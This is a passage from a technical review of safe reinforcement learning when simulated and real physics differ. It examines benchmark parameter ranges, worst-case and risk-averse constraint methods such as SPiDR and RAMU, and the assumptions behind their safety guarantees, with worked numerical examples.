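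Over many cycles the parameter spends about the same time in each part of its range, so the agent encounters nearly the same mix of values under both schedules, but in a different order. Under the uniform schedule, a pole of length 0.5 may follow one of length 2.3, and knowing the last value does not help predict the next. Consecutive values in the cyclic schedule are similar except at the reset, so an agent that keeps learning can follow the change. The reset tests how the agent handles a sudden change when it has just adapted to the opposite end of the range.

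The software has six other schedules, in which the value stays constant, wanders at random in both directions, drifts up or down until it stops at a limit, falls and resets, or moves back and forth between the two limits. A downward drift would suit a part that weakens and is never repaired. How well a schedule imitates wear also depends on the parameter. Damping in a dirty joint may well rise over time, but a pole does not grow longer with use, so a cyclic schedule for pole length imitates only the timing of wear.

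### The ranges in the Real-World RL Suite

For each machine in the training experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose one parameter that they expected to change the best policy. They gave each parameter four ranges, numbered here from 1 to 4 in order of increasing difficulty.

| Machine and parameter | Default | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole length | 1.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–3.0 |
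| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.225–0.4 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Quadruped, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.25–0.8 | 0.25–1.4 | 0.25–2.0 |
| Humanoid, joint damping | 0.1 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The Suite's combined benchmark also uses levels 1 to 3 as its easy, medium and hard settings, and adds delays, noise and sensor faults.

The same level changes some machines more than others. At level 3, the largest value is 2.3 times the default for the pole, 2.4 times for the thigh, 5.6 times for the shin and 10 times for the humanoid's damping. Some ranges extend in only one direction from the default. The quadruped's shins are never shorter than the default, so the Suite's training experiments don't test a quadruped with shorter shins.

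The humanoid's ranges are stranger because, as printed, the first three exclude the default joint damping of 0.1. Only level 4, supposedly the hardest, includes it. Even at level 1, the joints have six to eight times the default damping, so "easy" does not mean a small change, and an agent trained there never encounters the default humanoid. The first three ranges are all centred on 0.7, which suggests that whoever set them had a different starting value in mind or that the printed default is wrong. The high damping may contribute to the humanoid's very low scores on the easy combined benchmark, although the delays and faults could also explain them.

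### What a different pole length asks of the controller

A simplified pole shows what these numbers mean physically. Take a uniform pole of length $L$ and mass $m$ that stands on a fixed pivot without friction. Gravity acts at its midpoint, so the torque at angle $\theta$ from upright is $\tfrac{1}{2}mgL\sin\theta$, and the moment of inertia about the pivot is $\tfrac{1}{3}mL^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

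$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{3g}{2L}\sin\theta$$

For small angles, the tilt soon grows like $e^{\lambda t}$, with $\lambda = \sqrt{3g/2L}$. The mass cancels, so changing the pole's mass would not affect this fall. The growth rate $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so a 10% change in length changes it by about 5%. For each pole length in metres, the table gives $\lambda$ and the time a pole released at 1 degree takes to reach 12 degrees.

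| Pole length | $\lambda$ (per second) | Time from 1° to 12° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 0.45 s |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.59 s |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.69 s |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.83 s |
| 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.08 s |
| 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.26 s |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.43 s |

The controller must therefore react faster when the pole is short. At length 0.5, it has 0.24 seconds less to respond than at the default length, so any fixed delay in its sensors or motor takes up a larger share of the time available.

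A long pole leaves more time but causes a different problem. Suppose that the pivot sits on a cart and that the controller sets the cart's acceleration $a$ directly, using the rule $a = k\theta + k_d\dot{\theta}$. For small angles, the pole then follows

$$\ddot{\theta} = -\frac{3}{2L}\left[(k-g)\,\theta + k_d\,\dot{\theta}\right]$$

The pole returns to upright at any length if $k$ is greater than $g$ and $k_d$ is positive. But the damping ratio, which determines how far the pole swings past upright, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. If the designer tunes the rule to a damping ratio of 0.7 at length 1.0, the pole overshoots by about 5% of its initial tilt. With the same rule at length 2.3, the ratio falls to 0.46 and the overshoot rises to about 20%. The pole swings back and forth more, and the cart has to follow it.

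The two ends of a range can therefore test different abilities, and an average over the range weights them unequally. Under uniform sampling at level 3, only 28% of the poles are shorter than the default, so a policy that handles long poles well and short ones badly would still do well in most episodes. A plot of cost against pole length would show the weakness, and it is easy to draw when only one parameter changes.

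### Additive and multiplicative changes

The Suite gives the new values directly. Other papers give the change from the default, either as an amount to add, $p' = p + \delta$, or as a factor, $p' = \kappa p$. A factor has no units and makes the same proportional change to a light robot as to a heavy one, but it can't change a parameter whose default is zero. Sampling factors uniformly can also favor increases. For example, if $\kappa$ is uniform between 0.5 (halving) and 2 (doubling), two thirds of the draws make the parameter larger.

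Han and Feng use both kinds of change in Safety Gym's PointGoal2 task, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards and vases. They train on one set of parameter ranges and test on three others, which they call mild, medium and high out-of-distribution shift. Here $x$ and $y$ refer to motion along the floor and $z$ to turning.

| Ranges | Mass (factor) | Damping in $x$, $y$ (factor) | Damping in $z$ (factor) | Gear in $x$ (added) | Gear in $z$ (added) |
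|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5–1.5 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.7–1.0 | 0–0.2 | 0–0.1 |
| Mild | 0.8–2.0 | 0.7–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 | 0–0.25 | 0–0.05 |
| Medium | 0.5–2.0 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.7–1.0 | 0–0.25 | 0–0.1 |
| High | 0.4–2.0 | 0.3–1.3 | 0.4–1.5 | −0.2–0.4 | −0.2–0.3 |

The gear columns list additive changes, whose effect depends on the default gear. Adding 0.2 makes a motor 10% stronger if its default gear is 2, but twice as strong if the default is 0.2. A reader has to look up the default in the robot's model file to know how much stronger the motor becomes.

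In training and at the mild and medium levels, gear never falls below its default and damping never rises above it. Apart from the changes in mass, these robots are therefore at least as easy to move as the nominal one. Weaker motors and higher damping appear only at the high level, so a method could pass the mild and medium tests without ever controlling a robot with a worn motor.

### How much of an out-of-distribution range is new

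All three test levels overlap with the training ranges. For mass, training covers factors from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values are uniform draws, the share of mild draws that falls inside the training range is

$$\frac{1.5 - 0.8}{2.0 - 0.8} \approx 58\%$$

For each level, the table gives this figure and the share of simulators with every parameter inside its training range. The last column is also based on the assumption that the draws are independent, with one draw for damping in both $x$ and $y$.

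| Test level | Masses inside the training range | Simulators inside it on every parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 47% |
| Medium | 67% | 43% |
| High | 62.5% | 0.5% |

For mass alone, the mild level has the largest share of new values, because its upper limit is 2.0, the same as at the other levels, but it contains fewer of the light robots that the agent met in training. Across all the parameters together, mild and medium are nearly the same, and high is very different. The agent could have met almost half of the mild level's simulators in training.

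The name "out-of-distribution" is still defensible, because the test distribution as a whole differs from the training distribution and includes robots heavier than any in training. But the average cost at the mild level combines robots within the training range and robots outside it, so it can hide failures on the heaviest ones. Reporting the two groups separately would avoid this without extra runs.

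Overlap also doesn't measure how dangerous the new robots are. If only damping slows a robot of mass $m$, and the resistance is proportional to speed with coefficient $c$, then a motor force $F$ gives it a top speed of $F/c$. If the motor cuts out at that speed, the robot coasts a distance of $Fm/c^2$. With the gear at its default, the worst combination of mass and damping makes this distance 4.2 times the nominal value in the training ranges, 4.1 times at the mild level, 8 times at medium and 22 times at high. The heaviest mild robot is outside the training range, but it coasts no further than the worst robot in training because the mild level has a higher minimum damping. For a robot that has to stop before a hazard, coasting distance probably matters more than whether each parameter is within its training range.

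### Several changes at once in a driving task

Han and Feng also simulate a car in a line of traffic, with cost based on how quickly the gaps to neighbouring vehicles are closing. They multiply each of six parameters by a factor. The final column shows the share of the deployment range that lies inside the training range, again assuming values are drawn uniformly.

| Parameter | Default | Training factor | Deployment factor | Share inside training |
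|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle mass | 1,000 kg | 0.9–1.1 | 0.8–1.2 | 50% |
| Drag coefficient | 0.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.6 | 67% |
| Drive torque | 5,000 N | 1.5–2.0 | 1.5–2.5 | 50% |
| Brake torque | 18,000 N | 0.5–1.0 | 0.2–0.5 | 0% |
| Engine inertia | 0.4 s | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–2.0 | 50% |
| Tyre friction | 2.0 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.3–0.8 | 60% |

The strongest brakes in deployment are only as strong as the weakest in training. This is a much cleaner test of unfamiliar physics than the mild level of PointGoal2.

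Together, the changes make the test harder than any single change in the table does. In training, the worst case for braking is a force of 9,000 N on a 1,100 kg car, which gives a deceleration of 8.2 m/s². In deployment, it is 3,600 N on a 1,200 kg car, which gives 3.0 m/s². Tyre grip doesn't limit braking in either case. The worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s therefore rises from 24 m to 67 m. A policy that learned in training how closely it can safely follow another car would follow much too closely in the worst deployed car.

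Random sampling may miss such combinations. Han and Feng evaluate on 64 simulators. Suppose the dangerous cars are those in the worst fifth of the range for mass, brakes and friction all at once. Each independent draw has a $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ chance of being one, so a set of 64 contains none about 60% of the time. If the experimenter already knows which end of each range is dangerous, testing that combination directly takes fewer simulations than sampling until it appears.

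The table states that all entries are factors. Multiplying the default drag coefficient of 0.3 by the listed 0.3 to 0.5 gives 0.09 to 0.15, which is very low for a car. A coefficient of 0.3 to 0.5 would be ordinary, so either the simulated cars are unusually streamlined or the row is mislabelled and lists the coefficient itself. As printed, the training ranges for drag and drive torque also exclude the default car, much like the range for the humanoid's damping in the Suite.

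### Small, medium and large in different papers

In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) change gravity, contact friction, joint damping, the lengths of body parts and motor strength, and label the changes small, medium and large. Their study has no cost or budget, but it shows that the practice is also current outside safety research. A "medium" change can mean a pole of 0.7 to 1.7 times its default length in the Suite, several simultaneous changes with a mass factor of up to 2 in Han and Feng, or a shift in gravity or friction in Hemo and colleagues. The labels rank tests only within a paper, so a policy that passes one paper's medium test may not pass another's.

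The papers also differ in whether the altered machine represents the real world or the simulator. In the Suite's test of finished policies, the agent learns on the default machine and is then tested on an altered one. Hemo and colleagues do the reverse in several of their experiments, where the default machine represents the real world and the simulator that supplies extra training data has altered physics. Swapping the roles can change the difficulty even if the two machines stay the same. In the cart example, a rule tuned to a damping ratio of 0.7 at a pole length of 1.0 has a ratio of only 0.46 at length 2.3, and it overshoots. A rule tuned to 0.7 at length 2.3 has a ratio of 1.06 at length 1.0 and doesn't overshoot, provided it reacts fast enough.

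Changing different parameters can also have the same effect. How quickly the pole's fall accelerates depends only on $g/L$, so doubling gravity speeds up the fall exactly as much as halving the length. The effects differ once the cart moves, because length, unlike gravity, also changes how strongly the cart's acceleration turns the pole. Tilting gravity, as Hemo and colleagues do for the humanoid, is equivalent to standing the robot on a slope. Changing gravity can therefore be a reasonable substitute for changing something that varies in practice, although the Earth's gravity hardly varies.

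One way to compare such changes is by how much they alter the machine's next state, which is how Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap. Wendl and colleagues' theory considers every machine whose next state differs from the simulator's prediction by at most $u(s,a)$, a bound that can depend on the state $s$ and the action $a$. For the pole on a fixed pivot, shortening $L$ from 1.0 to 0.9 increases the angular acceleration by $1.6\sin\theta$ rad/s², which adds about $0.016\sin\theta$ rad/s to the angular velocity over a step of 0.01 seconds. The difference is zero when the pole is upright and greatest when it is horizontal, so a single constant bound would overstate the gap near upright, where a balancing policy keeps the pole most of the time.

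This measure puts changes in gravity, length and damping on the same scale, but it does not show how dangerous each change is. A small error that always pushes the cart towards the end of the track can add up over an episode, while a larger one that alternates in direction may cancel out. The designer would still have to run the policy and record the cost.

### Where the ranges come from

An experimenter could set a parameter's range by measurement, for example by weighing a robot with its lightest and heaviest loads, or timing how long its joints take to stop on a cold day and a warm one. They could also use ranges from earlier papers, or choose ones that make the experiment informative.

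The Suite's ranges come mostly from the last approach. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first varied each parameter to see which settings affected a trained policy, and used the results to choose what to vary during training. They set the levels of the combined benchmark after studying their effects on the learning algorithms. This suits a benchmark, since a change that affects no algorithm doesn't help compare them. The approach also explains why the quadruped's shins can be up to eight times their default length, which would be hard to justify as an error in measuring a real leg.

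For PointGoal2, Han and Feng write that *SPiDR* randomized very little because its method adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost, which can make the policy too cautious to learn when the training ranges are wide. Their own method estimates which machine it is controlling, so they train it on much wider ranges. This is sound engineering, but it makes the two methods harder to compare. If both train on the wide ranges, SPiDR works under conditions that its designers avoided. If each trains on its preferred ranges, one will have trained on more of the test machines than the other. Running both methods on both sets of ranges would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the ranges.

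For the driving task, Han and Feng give each factor a physical meaning and describe the defaults as calibrated. That explains why the parameters matter, but not why mass should vary by 20% in either direction. If the empty car weighs 1,000 kg, five adults of 75 kg each would raise the mass factor to almost 1.4, outside even the deployment range, while nothing in ordinary use would lower it to 0.8. The friction range also omits icy roads. Its lowest value corresponds to a coefficient of 0.6, which is plausible for a wet road, but the coefficient for ice is usually nearer 0.1.

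Unrealistic ranges are acceptable when the aim is to compare methods under identical conditions. One can also argue for making the ranges wider than any measurement supports, because the extra width may protect somewhat against effects that the simulator leaves out. But the number of violations depends on the range as much as on the policy. Suppose pole lengths are drawn uniformly and a policy breaks its limit only when the pole is longer than 2.0. The policy then fails in none of the simulators at level 2, 17% at level 3 and 37% at level 4. To turn these figures into a failure rate for real machines, the experimenter would need to know how often real poles are longer than 2.0.

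## What the theory guarantees when simulator and deployment differ

A guarantee that holds for every pole length in the range does not depend on how common each length is in practice. To enforce a safety constraint when the physics is uncertain, researchers have mainly tried limiting the average safety cost over random simulators, the worst cost over an uncertainty set, or a risk measure between the two.

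### Average, worst case and risk measure

Suppose a designer trains on two equally likely simulators with a cost budget of 25, and a policy has an expected cost of 5 in one and 35 in the other. Domain randomization limits the average cost, here 20, so it accepts the policy. If the real machine behaves like the second simulator, the expected cost is 10 over budget. More training would not help, because the policy already satisfies the constraint the designer set.

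The worst-case approach replaces the average with a maximum. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, define a robust CMDP, which adds an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics to the ordinary problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi) \le d$$

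Here $J_p$ and $C_p$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost under dynamics $p$, and inf and sup are the lowest and highest values over the set. The lowest reward and the highest cost can occur under different dynamics. For example, a car may get its lowest reward with a weak motor but its highest cost with weak brakes, so the policy has to prepare for both. Mankowitz and colleagues also define a version that takes the worst case for cost only, for machines where changes in the physics harm constraint satisfaction much more than reward.

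In a problem with finitely many states, repeated updates of the worst-case estimates for a fixed policy provably converge. An algorithm can therefore compute the worst-case cost in principle. The proof doesn't show that a neural network trained on a simulated walker has found a policy within budget.

A risk measure gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Queeney and Benosman use one called the Wang transform, whose parameter $\eta$ sets the degree of caution. With $\eta = 0.75$, the value they use, the weight on the worse of two equally likely simulators rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

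| Rule | Figure compared with the budget of 25 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | accept |
| Wang transform, $\eta = 0.75$ | 28.2 | reject |
| Worst case | 35 | reject |

With $\eta$ below about 0.43, the Wang transform would accept the policy too.

### An unsafe policy from nearly exact simulators

Averaging is not the only reason domain randomization can return an unsafe policy. As and colleagues construct an example in which it does so even though every simulator is nearly exact. The agent makes one decision and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 on every step, and the other gives neither.

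Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the error is 0.01. In every simulator, a bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 and a cautious action with probability 0.50. These probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51 on the real machine. Ending up in the costly state adds 99 to the discounted cost, and the budget is $99 \times 0.51 = 50.49$.

| Action | Cost in every simulator | Real cost | Real cost within 50.49? |
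|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50.49 | 51.48 | no |
| Cautious | 49.50 | 50.49 | yes |

The bold action earns more reward and just fits the budget in simulation, so the trained policy takes it. Limiting the worst case over these simulators would lead to the same choice, because they all give the same result. In deployment, the action exceeds the budget by only 2%, which might be tolerable on a real machine. But the designer couldn't detect this excess from the simulated results, or tell how much larger it could be.

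### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, builds on a bound for this excess. The bound comes from comparing episodes in which the policy runs in a simulator for some number of steps, then continues on the real machine from the same state. Switching one step later replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, which changes the cost only through the state it leads to.

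Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted cost on the real machine from state $s$ onwards. Adding up the replacements, from a fully real episode to a fully simulated one, gives

$$C_{*}(\pi) - C_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s'_{*}) - V(s'_{\xi})\right]$$

where $C_*$ is the real cost, $C_\xi$ the cost in the simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The next states $s'_*$ and $s'_\xi$ come from the real machine and the simulator, starting from the same state and action, which the policy reached in the simulator at step $t$.

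Two quantities limit each term. The first is the Wasserstein distance $D_\xi(s,a)$ between the two predictions of the next state. If both predictions are deterministic, this is the ordinary distance between the two next states. If they are random, it is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one prediction into the other. The second quantity is the Lipschitz constant $L_C$, the most that $V$ can change per unit of distance between states. Each term is then at most $\gamma^{t+1} L_C D_\xi$, and averaging over simulators gives

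$$C_{*}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1} L_C\, D_{\xi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In words, the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between simulated and real dynamics. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_C = 1$ and a distance of 0.01 at every step, the extra term is

$$\frac{0.99}{1-0.99}\times 1\times 0.01 = 0.99.$$

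A policy with a simulated cost of 24 would certainly stay within a budget of 25, but one with a simulated cost of 24.5 might exceed it.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is optimistic. In the example with two final states, moving from one to the other changes the future cost from 0 to 100, so $L_C$ is 100. The simulators are wrong only on the first step, and the bound adds $0.99 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.99$, which is exactly the actual excess cost. If they were off by 0.01 on every step, the bound would add 99, close to the maximum possible discounted cost.

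Neither this bound nor Wendl and colleagues' proofs cover the yes-or-no costs of most benchmarks, because a jump in the cost normally makes $V$ jump too. A designer could instead train on a cost that climbs from 0 to 1 just before the limit. This cost would never be lower than the yes-or-no cost, so a guarantee for it would also cover the yes-or-no cost. But a climb over a distance of 0.01 would typically mean an $L_C$ of 100 or more.

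### A factor that appears twice

As and colleagues write the extra term as

$$\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average distance over the states and actions that the policy visits, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ that add up to 1. This equals the sum above. To train a policy, they then turn the term into a penalty on each step and define a surrogate cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi} D_{\xi}(s,a).$$

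Summing this cost over an episode weights each step by $\gamma^t$, and these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The printed penalty already includes that factor, so the total counts it twice. The per-step penalty that matches the bound is $\gamma L_C D$. With the numbers above, this is 0.0099 per step and 0.99 in total, while the printed version is 0.99 per step and 99 in total.

The safety theorem still holds, because a larger penalty only makes the policy more cautious. However, the theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the penalized constraint, and with a budget of 25, a total penalty of 99 would rule out every policy. In the example with two final states, the matching penalty raises the simulated costs to 51.48 for the bold action and 50.49 for the cautious one, so training would correctly choose the cautious one. The printed penalty adds 99 to both costs, so neither action is acceptable.

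This matters little for the algorithm As and colleagues run, because they cannot compute the printed penalty. Both $L_C$ and the distance depend on the unknown real machine.

### Disagreement in place of distance

SPiDR replaces the unknown distance with disagreement among simulators. It passes the same state and action to $n$ simulators with randomly drawn parameters and adds up the variance of each component of the predicted next state:

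$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\left(s'_{1,j},\ldots,s'_{n,j}\right)$$

Training then uses the cost $c + \lambda v$, where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$. The penalty steers the policy away from states where the physical parameters make a large difference. Lowering the budget would also add a safety margin, but As and colleagues point out that this amounts to applying the same penalty in every state, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer states where the parameters matter less.

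Disagreement measures how much the simulators differ from one another, which need not reflect how far they are from the real machine. If the designer doubles the range of a parameter, $v$ roughly quadruples even though the real machine has not changed. If every simulator leaves out the drop in battery voltage under load, they can all predict the same wrong acceleration.

As and colleagues deal with this through assumptions. Let $\varepsilon$ limit how much the real machine, and each simulator, can differ from the mixture of all the simulators, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-state predictions. Then, with high probability, the largest distance $D_{\max}$ between any of the simulators and the real machine satisfies

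$$D_{\max} \le k_1 v + k_2\,\varepsilon + r_n$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants and the remainder $r_n$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding simulators reduces $r_n$ but leaves $k_2\varepsilon$ in place. The penalty $\lambda v$ can exceed the whole right-hand side only if $v$ never gets close to zero, so As and colleagues also assume a minimum spread among the predictions. They justify it by the noise in real systems.

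The result applies only loosely to robot simulators. If a simulator is deterministic and its parameters come from a continuous range, the divergence from the mixture is infinite, so the theorem requires noise in every transition. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, and its constants depend on that number, whereas joint angles and speeds are continuous. As and colleagues present this part as additional theoretical intuition, which seems accurate.

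As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by trial rather than computing it from these constants. They record the typical size of $v$ in simulation, pick values of $\lambda$ that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, and try the resulting policies on the real machine, starting with the largest $\lambda$. They then lower $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the first $\lambda$ is large enough, and they rely on prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy to judge that.

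### RAMU and its equivalence theorem

Queeney and Benosman's method, RAMU (for "risk-averse model uncertainty"), applies a risk measure at every transition. Let $\mu_{s,a}$ be a distribution over possible dynamics at state $s$ and action $a$. The policy's risk-adjusted future cost is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\;\rho_{\,p\sim\mu_{s,a}}\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p,\;a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]\right)$$

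where $\rho$ is the risk measure. An ordinary average in place of $\rho$ would treat all the possible dynamics neutrally. The alternatives include the Wang transform and the conditional value at risk, here taken over possible dynamics instead of episodes. RAMU treats reward in the same way, with extra weight on dynamics that lower it.

The software needs only one training simulator. It takes an observed move from $s$ to $s'$ and multiplies each component of the change by a random factor, between 0.8 and 1.2 in Queeney and Benosman's experiments. It repeats this to produce five alternative next states, then sorts them by estimated future cost. The Wang transform with parameter 0.75 gives them weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from worst to best. If the estimates are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, the weighted average is 39.4, compared with an unweighted average of 30 and a worst case of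 50.

Their theorem states that this problem is equivalent to one with a worst case in it. The constraint becomes

$$\sup_{q\in\mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\left[C_p(\pi)\right] \le d$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of distributions obtained by reweighting $\mu$. The proof uses a general property of such risk measures, which is that each one equals the highest average over some set of reweighted distributions. RAMU can therefore train against a worst case without searching for it.

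The worst case here is still an average over simulators, though. With two equally likely simulators and $\eta = 0.75$, reweighting can raise the probability of the worse one to 0.77 but not to 1. If a policy has a cost of 5 in one and 30 in the other, the highest reweighted average is 24.3. The policy therefore passes with a budget of 25, even though it exceeds that budget in the second simulator. Reweighting also can't add dynamics that $\mu$ excludes.

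Queeney and Benosman write that any policy trained with RAMU is guaranteed to deliver robust safety, while As and colleagues describe RAMU as lacking formal safety guarantees. The theorem supports a narrower claim than Queeney and Benosman's because it establishes only what the training problem means. Applying it to a real machine requires the further assumption that the machine's cost is no higher than the worst reweighted average. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the robustness depends on the user's choice of $\mu$ and $\rho$.

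### One pole for the whole episode, or a new one at every step

The theorem also requires $\mu$ to be rectangular, meaning that under $\mu$ the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the uncertainty everywhere else. Mankowitz and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about uncertainty sets and explain it with an imaginary opponent, "nature", which may pick different dynamics from the set at every time step.

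A changed pole length violates the rectangularity assumption, under which the cart could face a long pole on one step and a short one on the next. The pole has the same length whether it leans left or right, so changing that one number shifts the predictions at every state together.

The worst case can be too pessimistic if an opponent can change the physical parameters during a run. Suppose a policy has a cost of 20 on the left half of the track with a short pole, 20 on the right half with a long pole, and no other cost. If the pole stays the same, the total is 20, within a budget of 25. If an opponent swaps the short pole for the long one at the centre, the total is 40, so the policy violates the robust constraint even though it is safe with either pole.

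A risk measure can also err in the other direction, by understating the risk. Suppose half of all poles are long, and the cart crashes only if three transitions in a row go as they would with a long pole. If the pole stays the same for the whole episode, the crash probability is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the Wang transform at 0.75 gives the long pole a weight of 0.77 at each transition, so the estimate is $0.77^3$, or about 0.46. This is lower than the average over poles, even though the transform is meant to be cautious. A full worst case avoids this error because the opponent may choose the long pole all three times.

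Rectangularity describes errors that vary with the state fairly well, including effects that the simulator leaves out, though it is a poor description of a constant such as a pole's length. For example, no single gear setting reproduces a battery whose voltage sags under load, but an opponent that can choose the gear separately for each state and action can choose a low one whenever the motor works hard. If the uncertainty set allows gears between 80% and 100% of the default, it includes a battery that weakens the motor by up to 20% at those moments.

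### Two guarantees from 2026

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that does not assume the real machine resembles the simulator. Dejavu requires a policy that already runs safely on the real machine, and a simulator supplies a candidate to replace it. Before the candidate runs on that machine, Dejavu estimates its real cost from recorded episodes of the old policy.

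The estimate multiplies each recorded cost by a weight, which is the candidate policy's probability of taking the same actions divided by the old policy's. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.6, the weight is 1.2. The weights of successive actions are multiplied together, so ten such actions in a row give a weight of about 6.2. The candidate replaces the old policy only if an upper confidence limit on its weighted cost is within the budget.

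Each test may use only part of a fixed allowance for error, so the guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of replacements. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, the permitted probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was 10%, including 2.5% for the first policy. Safety is judged by expected discounted cost, not by single episodes.

The test remains valid even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator tends to produce candidates that fall below the budget by a smaller margin, and testing them takes more real data. When noise in the estimates dominates, halving the margin roughly quadruples the data needed. For their two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess allowed 10 million steps on the "production" machine, which was itself a simulator. A physical robot running at 50 steps per second would take about 56 hours to complete that many.

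Other assumptions replace the one about the simulator. The recorded episodes must be independent, and the real dynamics must stay fixed, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of gradual wear that the Real-World RL Suite imitates. The weights must also stay below a preset cap. Dejavu reduces any larger weight to the cap, which lowers the estimated cost and can make an unsafe candidate look safe. To detect this, Tangri and Calliess suggest checking the average weight after capping, which should be 1. A lower average means that the cap has lowered some weights.

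Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, address a narrower gap. In a quadrotor, tilt affects horizontal motion, but position and velocity do not directly affect tilt. They train a policy on a simplified model where the policy sets the tilt directly. On the full model, the policy outputs a target tilt, and a conventional controller tracks it with a lag.

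Their guarantee concerns the probability of staying inside a safe region at every step of an episode. If the probability of leaving it in the simplified model is at most $\delta$, then in the full model

$$P(\text{safe throughout}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ limits how strongly a tilt error affects the next position and velocity, and $e_0$ is the initial tilt error. After each step, a fraction $\alpha$ of the error remains, and each unit of change in the requested tilt adds $\beta$ of new error. The total of those changes over the episode is at most $D$.

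For example, with $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $e_0 = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy is safe with probability at least 95% if the requested tilt changes by a total of 1 over the episode. If the tilt changes by 0.05 on each of 1,000 steps, $D$ is 50 and the lower limit falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is most useful for short episodes or smooth commands.

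Rabiei and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated quadrotor, running each controller setting from 100 starting conditions. The quadrotor left the safe region only when the controller was both slow and weakly damped, which agrees with the direction of the bound but does not test its size. The proof also assumes that the simplified model is exactly right once the tilt is known. A wrong mass would violate this assumption, because the same thrust would produce a different acceleration. The theorem therefore covers a lag missing from the training model, but not the altered masses that benchmarks use to imitate a new machine.

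### Whether the real machine is in the set

With a worst-case constraint, the proof of safety on the real machine takes one line. If the real dynamics $p^*$ belong to $\mathcal{P}$, then

$$C_{p^*}(\pi) \le \sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi) \le d.$$

The coverage assumption is that $p^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. SPiDR similarly requires its penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true distance. A proof can show that a policy is safe on every robot that meets such a condition, but not that a particular robot meets it. More simulation cannot show this either, because every simulated transition comes from dynamics that the designer chose.

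Measurements on the real machine can refute coverage more easily than they can confirm it. Allowing for sensor noise, a single recorded transition that no member of the set could have produced is enough to reject the set. But even many transitions that fit don't show whether the set covers what happens in states the robot has not visited. These are likely to include the states near its limits, since a careful operator keeps the robot away from them.

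A designer who is unsure can widen the set, but the resulting policy will be more cautious. To cover poles from 0.3 to 3.0 times the default length, the policy must reserve track for the longest pole and react fast enough for the shortest. If the set is too wide, no policy satisfies the constraint across all of it, and the designer has to measure the pole or accept a weaker guarantee.

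## Simulated tests of trained policies under changed physics

A designer cannot prove that the real machine belongs to the uncertainty set, but can test how a policy behaves on machines it wasn't trained on. In the simplest test, the designer freezes a trained policy and runs it in simulators with altered physics. Because the policy stays the same, any change in its average cost beyond random variation comes from the physics.

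### From reward to constraints

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested trained policies under changed physics for the Real-World RL Suite, but recorded only the reward. Later that year, Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated how a mismatch between training and deployment affects an agent's constraints. They trained a policy under a constraint with D4PG, a standard algorithm, then kept the policy fixed and tracked its reward and constraint separately as they altered the simulated cart-pole, walker and quadruped.

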